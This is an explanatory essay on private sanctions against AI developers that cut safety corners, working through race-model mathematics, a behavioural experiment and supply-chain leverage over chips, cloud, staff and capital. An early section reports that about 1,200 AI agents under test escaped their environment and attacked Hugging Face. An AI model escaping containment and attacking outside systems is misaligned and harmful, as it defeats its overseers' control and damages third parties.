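# Refusing to collaborate with unsafe AI developers as a sanction in competitive markets

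## What it means to sanction an unsafe AI developer privately

An AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents that carry out tasks on their own. A handful of frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. These companies compete hard, but they all depend on other people and organisations. They buy chips, rent data centres, recruit from the same small pool of researchers, sell to businesses that could buy elsewhere, and build on each other's published work.

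AI developers depend on other parties, which gives those parties leverage over them. A private sanction is a penalty that parties other than the state impose on a developer in response to its conduct, in this case neglect of safety. For example, a supplier may turn down an order, a researcher may turn down a job, a rival may stop sharing its results, or an employee may go to a newspaper. A developer is unsafe if it omits precautions that others take, or that the law or its own commitments require. Companies and their critics often disagree about who fits that description, and a refusal meant as discipline can look to the target like a commercial attack.

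The question became practical in 2026. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that in July about 1,200 AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped their test environment, and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for the industry to slow down together. The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Amodei also requested an antitrust waiver, and *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the debate over that request.

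 Such a waiver would be a legal exemption that lets competitors coordinate on specified safety matters.

### Why a developer may gain by skipping precautions

Precautions take time and money that a company may never recover. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a careful developer pays for better data, testing before and after release, research into the system's social effects and sometimes new technical work to make the system reliable. It must also be ready to delay a release or abandon a project. It has to limit the performance of some products, for example by capping a self-driving car's speed, and leave others unbuilt, such as a facial recognition system that would erode civil liberties.

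A sanction may hurt an unsafe developer most by delaying it. The first company to reach a market can patent its methods or keep them secret, make it hard for users to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals do. If those advantages are large, a developer that skips precautions and arrives early can earn more than a careful one that arrives late. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantages may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader, learn from its mistakes and wait for regulations to settle, and some research on other industries finds that they often do better. If being first is worth little, developers gain little by cutting corners, so there is less for a sanction to correct.

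People inside the companies have described the competitive pressure. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Another OpenAI safety researcher left some months later and warned that even if one laboratory wants to develop AI responsibly, others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. Testimony from two people who left one company is evidence of how insiders saw the race, but it is a poor measure of how much safety work the race displaced.

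Drug companies race too, without a general collapse in safety. Askell and colleagues think this is because customers, courts and regulators make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected all of these forces to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how risky a complex model is, much of the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought it, and a large enough disaster would exceed what any company or insurer could pay. They also found little regulation aimed at AI. Some US states now have laws on frontier models, but the other reasons still hold.

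The result can be a collective action problem, a situation in which all the parties would be better off if everyone cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. To cooperate, in this setting, is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and to defect is to fall below it. The companies can go on competing over everything else. Take two developers, and let the payoff to one of them be *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone skips precautions, and *d* if both skip them. If it believes that the other will be careful with probability *p*, then caution pays when

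*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

With the invented values *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, caution is worth 3*p* and carelessness 1 + 4*p*, so carelessness is better whatever the developer believes about its rival. If a careful developer can reduce a careless rival's payoff by 3, *c* falls to 2 and caution is better once *p* exceeds one half. If applying the sanction also reduces the careful developer's own payoff by 1, *b* falls to −1 and the threshold rises to two thirds. So even with a stiff penalty, a developer needs some trust that its rival will be careful, and it needs more when imposing the penalty reduces its own payoff.

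Repeated interaction should make private sanctions more effective, because a developer that expects to meet the same rivals again has a reputation to protect and retaliation to fear. But Askell and colleagues caution that if AI advances very quickly, the race comes closer to a game that the companies play once, and this caveat matters more now than it did in 2019. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which a careless developer moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, a safe developer moves at speed 1, and careful rivals may drop their own precautions to avoid falling further behind.

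### Three channels for a sanction

In the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, de Neufville summarises his paper with Baum, which divides proposals for solving collective action problems in AI into government regulation, private markets, and self-organisation by the community concerned. Private sanctions draw on the last two. Self-organisation has a mixed record in other industries. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a US chemicals industry programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and which observers generally rate as more successful. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the scheme and punish offenders. If so, purely private sanctions are at a disadvantage.

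The idea of specifically slowing an unsafe developer comes from Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*. They model a race in which a safe developer can slow an unsafe one, but doing so also slows the safe developer. They suggest it could do this by "reporting misconduct to authorities and media" or through "refusal to share and collaborate with companies not following the same deontological principles" (rules of professional duty). They spend only one sentence on this suggestion. Their model shows how a loss of speed would affect the race, but they assume that reporting or refusal can cause that loss.

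A third channel, between refusal and reporting, is the exchange of information among the parties. Developers might tell one another about accidents and near misses, or a customer might warn other customers. This can hurt a developer's reputation directly, but it mainly guides the other channels, because people have to know which developer is unsafe before they can refuse to deal with it. In the model, the safe player can observe what its rival did in the previous round and respond to it. Outside the model, when a developer neglects tests or ignores warnings, outsiders usually can't see it. Askell and colleagues point out that there may be no clear line between keeping to a safety agreement and breaking it, and that a company may fall short without intending to.

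Han and colleagues also consider the reverse of a sanction, in which safe developers help each other with knowledge, staff or other support. Such help can itself be a sanction, because a developer that shares its safety research only with careful rivals penalises the others by leaving them out.

### Who could apply one

The model has only developers in it. In the actual industry many other parties hold something that a developer needs.

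| Party | What it can withhold | What it can pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Joint research, joint safety tests, access to their own models | Accidents, near misses and test results |
| Suppliers of chips, computing and data | Hardware, data-centre capacity, early delivery | Signs that a customer has broken the terms of supply |
| Customers | Purchases and renewals | Failures they met, and their reasons for leaving |
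| Researchers and employees | Their labour and their collaboration | Misconduct they witnessed |
| Outside evaluators | Testing, or a favourable finding | Dangerous behaviour and broken commitments |
| Investors | New capital and their votes | Doubts about how the company manages risk |

In theory, suppliers look best placed to sanction a developer. Felstead notes that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company has a near monopoly over advanced chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML has a tighter one over the lithography machines that chipmakers need. Substitution, in which the target gets a withheld input from another source, is hardest when there is only one source. But refusing to sell could reduce a dominant supplier's own revenue. Askell and colleagues suggest rewarding good conduct with early access to the newest computing power, a milder measure that makes careless developers wait.

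The claimed results of private refusals mostly involve researchers. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls asking new recruits who had joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so, and he has sometimes seen the same with customers and the media. He names neither the companies nor the practices, and he runs Anthropic, which benefits from the story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever it values, which may lead rivals to overrate how much the practice matters to recruits. Even so, Amodei's account is a plausible example of many small refusals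 influencing a large company.

Evaluators know more than customers do, but they need the developer's permission for access. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, both then gave less access than they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access will hesitate to embarrass that company.

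Rivals probably understand a developer's methods best, but they also have the worst conflict of interest. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company may interfere with a competitor's progress simply to get ahead, and they restrict their model to safe players who respond to unsafe behaviour, a restriction that doesn't apply in a real market. Karpf (2026) makes a political version of this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He grants that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but asks whether the industry should police itself at all, given that the company proposing the rules was, in his judgement, winning the race.

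### Acting alone, acting together and pausing together

A unilateral refusal is one party's own decision not to deal with another. A group boycott, which lawyers also call a concerted refusal to deal, is an agreement between two or more parties not to deal with a third. The difference is the agreement, not the number of people refusing, so a hundred researchers who each decide independently to turn down the same company have made a hundred unilateral refusals.

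A single party that refuses to collaborate is easy to replace. A group can close off the substitutes, but its agreement to act together attracts antitrust law, which protects competition. Felstead shows how easily a unilateral act can become an agreement. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A promise only to stop competing might count as a unilateral act, but assistance presumably needs the other project's consent, which may create an agreement. Four subscribers to AI services made the same distinction when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they object only to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company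 slowing its own work for safety. A court may reject their theory.

The lawsuit concerns a joint slowdown, not a sanction. Holland & Knight define pacing agreements as coordinated commitments among frontier laboratories to slow capability growth until safety research catches up. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) outlines a stricter form, a coordinated pause in which a laboratory whose model fails a safety threshold notifies its competitors, and all of them stop developing models of that kind until they have dealt with the risk. Felstead also discusses an essay in which Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for slower progress.

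Developers that pause together have agreed to do so, and they roughly keep their positions relative to each other, although developers outside the agreement catch up. A sanction doesn't require the target's consent, and the target falls behind developers that continue their work. In the payoffs above, a pause moves both developers from *d* to *a*, while a sanction lowers *c* for the one that defects. Sanctions become relevant to a pause when a member breaks it, because the remaining members then need some way to penalize the breach.

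### Four tests of effectiveness

Whether a sanction works depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does it cost the target anything?
2. Does it slow the target?
3. Does it change the target's conduct?
4. Who gains the ground that the target loses?

A sanction can succeed by one measure and fail by another. A developer may lose customers to bad press while its training runs continue on schedule. A shortage of chips may delay a model by some months, but the developer then releases it with the same tests missing, and perhaps with less patience for testing. Conduct can also improve without any detectable loss of speed, as in Amodei's story about recruits, where rivals adopted a practice because they wanted to hire. And a refusal can fail at the outset if the target finds another supplier within a week. The sanctioners' own losses also matter, because they determine how long the pressure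 lasts. Everyone who fears an unsafe developer benefits when someone else restrains it, so each has a reason to leave the burden to others, which economists call free riding.

The effect of a private sanction depends partly on who gains from it. If customers leave a careless developer for a company with no better precautions, the sanction shifts market share without reducing the danger. People disagree about whether it helps even when the business goes to a more careful company. Amodei holds that a responsible company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and on that view staff and customers who leave a worse laboratory for Anthropic strengthen another competitor in the same race.

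## How much a sanction must slow the unsafe developer

In the race model of Han and colleagues, a sanction works best when it slows the unsafe developer enough for the careful one to win. A weaker sanction helps only over a narrow range of risks. The slowing required depends mostly on how much speed the unsafe developer gains by skipping precautions. This speed advantage is an input to the model, so the model can be used to calculate the penalty needed for a given advantage, but not to estimate the advantage in the actual industry.

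### The race without a sanction

Two developers race to complete *W* steps of development. Whoever finishes first wins a prize *B*, and they split it if they finish together. In each round they also divide a smaller benefit *b*, the revenue from their intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds. A careful developer pays a safety cost *c* per round and advances one step. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves at the higher speed *s*, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. But it runs the risk, with probability *p_r*, that a disaster destroys everything it has earned. (The letters *b* and *c* stood for other payoffs in the previous section.)

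The model compares developers by their average payoff per round. In a short race *B*/*W* is much larger than *b*, and the prize decides nearly everything. If we leave out *b* and *c*, the averages are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/*W* | (1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/2*W* |

Developers as a group earn more by being careful when

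*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*

They may end up unsafe all the same. Han and colleagues imagine a population of developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. Careful development is the likelier of the two to take over such a population if it earns more against an even mix of careful and unsafe rivals. This is the inequality from the previous section with *p* set to one half, and here it becomes

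*B*/2*W* + 0 > (1 − *p_r*)·(*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), which simplifies to *p_r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

For an unsafe developer that moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one (*s* = 1.5), the two thresholds for the chance of disaster are 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, safe development prevails on its own because unsafe development is too likely to ruin the developer. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also earns developers more on average. Between the two thresholds, developers face a dilemma because they would all earn more if they were all careful, but imitation leads them to be unsafe.

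Han and colleagues most often use *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. If the chance of disaster is 0.6, two careful developers earn 51 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 31 each. When an unsafe developer meets a careful one, the unsafe one earns about 61 and the careful one earns 0.6. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does, but when both are unsafe, both earn less than if both had been careful.

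In many repeated games, players can sustain cooperation by cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Han and colleagues tried this strategy in the race and found that it changed neither threshold. The unsafe developer gains a lead of *s* − 1 steps in the first round. Its rival then drops its own precautions and matches its speed but never catches up, and the lead is enough to win the whole prize. Threatening to cut corners in return therefore doesn't deter anyone in a short race, so a careful developer needs a response that removes the lead.

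### Equal penalties

Han and colleagues therefore add a developer that stays careful and punishes its rival for acting unsafely. After each unsafe round, the rival's speed falls by *s_β* and the punisher's by *s_α*. They first analyze the case where both lose the same amount.

The target is then still the faster of the two and still wins, but it finishes later. It covers *s* steps in the first round, before the penalty begins, and the remaining *W* − *s* steps at the lower speed *s* − *s_α*. The number of rounds it needs is

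*r* = 1 + (*W* − *s*)/(*s* − *s_α*) = (*W* − *s_α*)/(*s* − *s_α*)

Its average payoff from the prize falls from (1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/*W* to (1 − *p_r*)·*B*/*r*. Punishers who meet each other behave like any two careful developers and earn *B*/2*W*. So a punishing developer does better than an unsafe one, against an even mix of the two, when

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p_r*)·(*B*/*r* + *sB*/2*W*), which simplifies to *p_r* > 1 − 1/(*s* + 2*W*/*r*)

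The preprint by Han and colleagues gives the last term as 2*Wr*, and both the preprint and the journal version state that a smaller *r* makes the condition easier to meet. These appear to be mistakes. The preceding line in both versions gives 2*W*/*r*, and their advice to punish as hard as possible follows only if a larger *r* makes the condition easier to meet.

With *s* = 1.5 and *W* = 100, the formula gives these results:

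| Speed lost by each side | Target's speed | Punisher's speed | Rounds the target needs | Safety prevails above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 67 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 132 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | never finishes | 0.33 |

A penalty of 0.75 doubles the time the unsafe developer needs but closes only about a quarter of the gap between 0.78 and 0.33. The dilemma disappears when the unsafe developer stops altogether, but by then the punisher is moving backwards, which Han and colleagues interpret as punishment that destroys existing development.

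The punisher's loss does not affect the threshold in this case, because a careful developer that was going to lose the race anyway gives up almost nothing by slowing down further. This is why Han and colleagues find that even very inefficient punishment can promote safety in a race. In most other models of cooperation, punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the target. The result is hard to apply to a company, which would have to pay its staff and data-centre bills while moving at a quarter of its normal speed.

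The benefit of equal penalties also depends on how the model counts payoffs. It averages them over rounds, so a prize that takes twice as long to win is worth half as much. If developers cared only about the total, the payoff table would contain *B*/2, 0, (1 − *p_r*)·*B* and (1 − *p_r*)·*B*/2. Careful development would then prevail above a risk of two thirds whatever the value of *s*, and slowing both sides equally would not change that threshold unless it stopped the race. Real developers are somewhere between these two cases. Delay costs them revenue and may worry their investors, but a company that expects to dominate a market for decades will not value that position half as much if it takes four years to reach instead of two.

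### When the careful developer overtakes

A sanction has a much larger effect if it changes who wins. After the first round the punisher has *W* − 1 steps left at speed 1 − *s_α*, and the target has *W* − *s* steps left at speed *s* − *s_β*. The punisher finishes first if

(*W* − 1)/(1 − *s_α*) < (*W* − *s*)/(*s* − *s_β*)

In a race of many rounds the one-round lead hardly matters, and the punisher wins roughly when it is the faster of the two:

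*s_β* − *s_α* > *s* − 1

The sanction must slow the target by more than its whole speed advantage plus whatever speed the punisher loses. With *s* = 1.5, a sanction that cuts the target's speed by 0.7 and the punisher's by 0.1 is enough. The punisher then moves at 0.9 and finishes in 111 rounds, while the target moves at 0.8 and would need 124. Cutting the target's speed by only 0.3, with the same loss to the punisher, is too weak because the target still moves at 1.2 and wins in about 83 rounds. The threshold for safety then falls only from 0.78 to 0.74.

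A small increase in the penalty can remove the risk threshold for punishing entirely. Suppose the punisher always loses 0.1. A penalty of 0.55 on the target lowers the threshold to 0.71, while a penalty of 0.65 removes it, because the unsafe developer then wins nothing against a punisher and punishing is worthwhile at any level of risk. Private sanctions in the form of partial refusals may therefore achieve a great deal together, even if each achieves little alone, provided their combined penalty is large enough to remove the threshold.

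The slowdown a sanction must cause depends on *s*. Even if the sanction did not slow the punisher at all, it would have to remove (*s* − 1)/*s* of the target's speed. That is 9% if skipping precautions makes a developer 10% faster, a third if the gain is 50%, and half if its speed doubles. Losing a supplier or a group of researchers could plausibly cause a 9% slowdown, but halving a frontier developer's speed would be far harder. Evidence on refusals is needed to establish how large real penalties are.

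The model also unrealistically assumes that the penalty begins right after the first unsafe round and stays the same until the race ends. In practice, late detection or substitution would leave gaps. With penalties of 0.7 and 0.1, the punisher gains 0.1 steps on the target in each round when the sanction is in force and loses 0.5 in each round when it isn't. To win, it must keep the sanction in force for about five rounds in six. If it starts late, it must start by about round 18 of a race that the unsafe developer would otherwise finish in round 67, so a sanction that would have worked from the beginning can fail if the evidence arrives halfway through.

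### More developers and longer races

Han and colleagues model punishment between two players only, but their earlier paper includes a race among *N* developers without punishment. The collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s*. The threshold above which safety prevails rises to

1 − 1/(*N*·*H_N*·*s*), where *H_N* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*

With five developers and *s* = 1.5, it is 0.94, compared with 0.78 for two. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and one can take the prize from all the careful ones.

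This is a problem for a sanction against a single company. In a race between two developers, whatever slows the unsafe one helps the careful one, but in a race among five with two unsafe developers, a sanction that stops one of them may let the other win. To change the result, the careful developers would have to slow every unsafe rival below their own speed. They might share the burden, which would make *s_α* smaller for each of them, but the model doesn't cover this.

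The results also assume a short race. When *W* is so large that *B*/*W* is much smaller than *b*, developers' payoffs come mainly from what they earn each round, and the final prize has little influence. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a race of a million rounds, where *b* = 4 and *B* = 10,000. In that race, careful developers and those that copy their rival's last move do well against unsafe ones, and the chance of being found out matters more than speed. A developer that is found out in the model earns nothing that round, much as a company might if customers abandoned its product after a scandal.

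The best kind of sanction depends on what the target is competing for. Slowing its research hurts a company that hopes to reach a decisive breakthrough first, but losing customers would do more harm to a company that depends on current sales. Frontier developers want both the breakthrough and the sales, although these are separate cases in the model.

### When a sanction can do harm

Han and colleagues regard unsafe development as desirable below the lower threshold, where disaster is unlikely compared with the speed gained, and they call a sanction that suppresses it there over-regulation. In their simulations, this happens when punishment slows the punisher only a little but slows the target so much that the punisher overtakes. A sanction this strong works in the dilemma, but it also suppresses unsafe development at every other level of risk, including levels where moving fast is better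 in the model.

The results depend heavily on whose welfare the model counts. It defines the collective good as the developers' average payoff, and in the main version a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a disaster destroys some or all of the rival's earnings too. In a short race, both thresholds stayed the same, because a careful developer that loses to an unsafe one has earned almost nothing that a disaster could destroy.

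People outside the race could lose far more, and they don't appear in either version. Suppose a disaster also costs the public *k* times what a careful developer earns per round, averaged in the same way. The group as a whole, now including the public, prefers safety when

1 > (1 − *p_r*)·*s* − *p_r*·*k*, which simplifies to *p_r* > (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *k*)

For *s* = 1.5, the threshold falls from its original value of 0.33 when *k* = 0 to 0.04 when *k* = 10. The range in which a sanction could do harm by suppressing useful risk-taking shrinks to almost nothing, and the range in which the dilemma occurs expands to replace it. Fast development can also benefit the public, which would push the threshold back up. But for a technology whose failures would mostly hurt outsiders, the warning about over-regulation is weaker than it appears in the model.

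A more practical danger is that the punishers misjudge the risk. Han and colleagues point out that the effects of a new technology are hard to know until people use it widely, and a strong sanction based on a false alarm would slow a developer for no benefit. This objection applies even if we give great weight to the public's losses.

### Rewards and commitments

Han and colleagues compare punishment with a reward, in which a careful developer speeds up another careful developer by *s_β* and slows itself by *s_α*. If two such developers help each other, each moves at 1 + *s_β* − *s_α*. Against an unsafe rival they give no help and lose as before. Safety then prevails when

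*p_r* > 1 − (1 + *s_β* − *s_α*)/(3*s*)

A reward lowers the threshold only if the receiver gains more than the giver loses, whereas a penalty lowers it even when both sides lose the same amount. With *s* = 1.5, a reward that gives the receiver 0.7 and takes 0.1 from the giver lowers the threshold to 0.64. As shown above, a penalty that takes 0.7 from the unsafe developer and 0.1 from the safe one makes the safe developer faster and works at any level of risk.

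Rewards also attract developers that accept help and give none. These always earn more than helpers, so helpers remain rare in the simulations. Helpers are still useful because they can displace unsafe developers and then give way to careful ones that don't help. Punishment has a similar weakness. When every developer is careful, punishers earn the same as developers that never punish, so the population can drift towards developers that never punish, and unsafe developers can then spread again.

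In the dilemma, Han and colleagues find punishment at least as good as reward in most cases. The exceptions are rewards that require giving up a lot but bring the receiver far more, such as giving up 1.5 steps to move the receiver ahead by 3. At low risk, rewards have the advantage of not suppressing unsafe development. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the risk is unknown, and that sanctions may be stronger when it is clearly high. Rewards also make careful developers faster, which they don't count as a drawback but someone worried about the pace of AI itself would.

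A third possibility is to punish only developers who break a promise to be safe. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a race in which developers decide beforehand whether to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both sides accept it. Those who accept and then cut corners face a penalty from the rival or an outside institution. Those who decline are not punished for being unsafe. The paper reports that this arrangement avoids over-regulation and produces more safety in the dilemma than punishment alone.

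The payoffs suggest why. In the main version of the model, a developer willing to commit is careful only when its rival commits too, and otherwise it skips precautions. An unsafe developer that declines the agreement therefore never meets a slow, careful rival that it can easily beat. It meets another unsafe one and earns (1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/2*W*, and so does the rival. Two developers that commit to each other earn *B*/2*W*. If commitment itself costs nothing, committing does better against an even mix when

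*B*/2*W* + (1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/2*W* > 2·(1 − *p_r*)·*sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p_r* > 1 − 1/*s*

That is exactly the point at which developers as a group prefer safety, so the dilemma disappears. Penalties are still necessary against developers that sign an agreement and then cheat. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, the penalty slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, which leaves the cheat slower than the punisher.

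An agreement whose members cut corners against everyone who hasn't signed is uncomfortable, but the results may not need that threat. Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes in a variant in which these players stay careful regardless. The larger problem for AI is that a scheme that punishes only broken commitments gives nobody a reason to sanction a developer that never made one, even if that developer is the most dangerous. However, a published commitment gives punishers a clearer standard than a general charge of being unsafe, and makes them less likely to penalise risks that were worth taking.

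### Could a sanction make the target less careful?

A sanction is meant to make the target fall behind, and people who fall behind may take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a version of the race. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online, each playing a company that competed with one rival to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race had a 0.2 probability of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

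Players earned money in each round, with payoffs that match *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 in the original model. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 units, or 50 in a tie. A winner or tied player then risked losing everything. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' two preregistered hypotheses failed. Players were no less likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis the researchers did afterwards.

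The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. When the two were level and a player had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of choosing unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe rather than safe. When both had just chosen safe, each step a player was behind in the race was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. That estimate is fragile because it is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis accounts for each player's first choice and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it does not.

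A sanction, however, would target a player that has just been unsafe against a careful rival, and for that player the estimated effect of being behind is reversed. The regression gives a coefficient of −0.296 for each step of lead, and adds 0.466 if the player's own last choice was unsafe. The sum is +0.17, so an unsafe player who was behind was slightly *less* likely to be unsafe again than one who was ahead. The difference is small and may be noise, but it does not support the idea, which the paper's title might suggest, that slowing an unsafe developer will make it more reckless.

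Players in the experiment fell behind because of their own choices and their rival's, not because anyone imposed a sanction. A company that blames its competitors for a delay might react with more anger than a player who chose to go slowly. According to the paper, its estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next. Real companies also have far more at stake, and their boards and managers make such decisions over months.

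Even so, the experiment suggests that a failed sanction may have its worst effect on the company that imposes it. A careful developer that sees its rival cutting corners is in the position where the experiment's players most clearly tended to copy their rival. If it then slows itself down to impose a penalty too weak to change the race, it falls further behind and has more reason to abandon its own precautions. The danger is greater if many others watch the unsafe developer. Most of these models assume that every developer is equally likely to meet and copy every other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the assumption that developers are alike, and Fernández Domingos and Han cite it among studies showing that differences between developers can alter how common unsafe behaviour becomes.

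A sanction could still backfire if the target has precautions left to drop. Developers in the model can only choose between safe and unsafe, so one that is already unsafe cannot get worse. A real company that had cut its testing from three months to one could respond to a shortage of staff or chips by cutting it to a week. The model's punisher partly guards against this by penalising a rival only after an unsafe round. A target that restores its precautions regains full speed in the next round, so it can recover some of what it lost without taking more risks. A refusal that continued regardless of the target's behaviour would remove that option.

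## Refusing to supply or work with a developer

Most refusals do little harm to an AI developer, because it can get the same thing elsewhere. In the race model, if skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster (*s* = 1.5), a sanction must slow it by a third before a careful rival can win. Losing chips or computing power could plausibly do that, but the companies that sell them have strong reasons to keep selling.

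### What a frontier developer needs from others

The replacement times in this table are rough judgements based on the cases described below it, since nobody appears to have measured them.

| Input | How concentrated supply is | Time to replace | Has a supplier refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One company makes nearly all the most advanced ones | A year or more | Yes, under government export rules |
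| Cloud computing | Three companies have over 60% of the market | Months | Yes, but not to a frontier developer over safety |
| Rivals' models | A few closed models lead, with open ones some months behind | Days | Yes, several times |
| Data and labelling | Many labelling firms, but some data has a single owner | Weeks for labelling | Yes, for commercial reasons |
| Outside evaluation | A few specialist groups and government institutes | Weeks, or the developer goes without | No clear case |
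| Capital | Many investors, but few who can supply billions | Months | Allegedly, at a rival's request |
| Staff | A small pool of experienced researchers | Months | Yes, singly and once nearly as a whole company |
| Research exchange | Widely spread, and much of it published | Little to replace | Yes, against a university |
| Distribution | Apple and Google run the main phone app stores, but the web is open | Weeks to months | Yes, to a social network |

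Chips are the hardest input to replace. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and its share of the most advanced chips is higher. By most estimates, Nvidia, which designs chips and has TSMC make them, has more than 80% of the market for AI chips. A developer can switch to another chip designer. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. But switching at scale is slow. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, the companies planned the first large delivery for the second half of 2026. AMD also relies on TSMC, so a refusal by TSMC would leave a developer with very few alternatives.

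TSMC has stopped supplying customers, most prominently the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, because US export rules required it. No chipmaker is publicly known to have turned away a developer over its safety record. A chipmaker that did so would lose some of its largest orders, and several suppliers also invest in their customers. Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon and Google already owned stakes in it. A supplier that refused to serve a developer it had invested in would lose revenue, and its stake in the developer would fall in value.

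Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had just over 60% of the market for cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers over their conduct. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, saying Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. The newspaper's sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

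A frontier developer would take longer to move than either of those customers because it needs far more computing power, but it could also build its own data centre. After talks with Oracle about a larger cloud deal ended in 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up a data centre in Memphis and had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in 122 days. So even a refusal by a large cloud company might delay a rich developer by only about four months, if it could still buy chips.

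Labelling firms pay people to write and grade the answers that models learn from, and developers can quickly switch from one firm to another. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest labelling firms, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved work to its competitors. Data that only one company owns is harder to replace, but the owner cannot take back what a developer has already collected. Musk ended OpenAI's access to Twitter's data in December 2022, shortly after buying Twitter, but this could only affect later training.

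Refusing to evaluate a developer's models probably wouldn't slow the developer down, and skipping outside tests may even allow an earlier release. The refusal matters only if customers, insurers or regulators require an evaluation report, or if the press covers the evaluator's departure.

A developer with good prospects can usually replace investors who refuse to fund it, because there are many others. In his 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk accused the company of telling investors not to fund rivals such as xAI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Whether or not OpenAI did this, xAI raised $6 billion that December.

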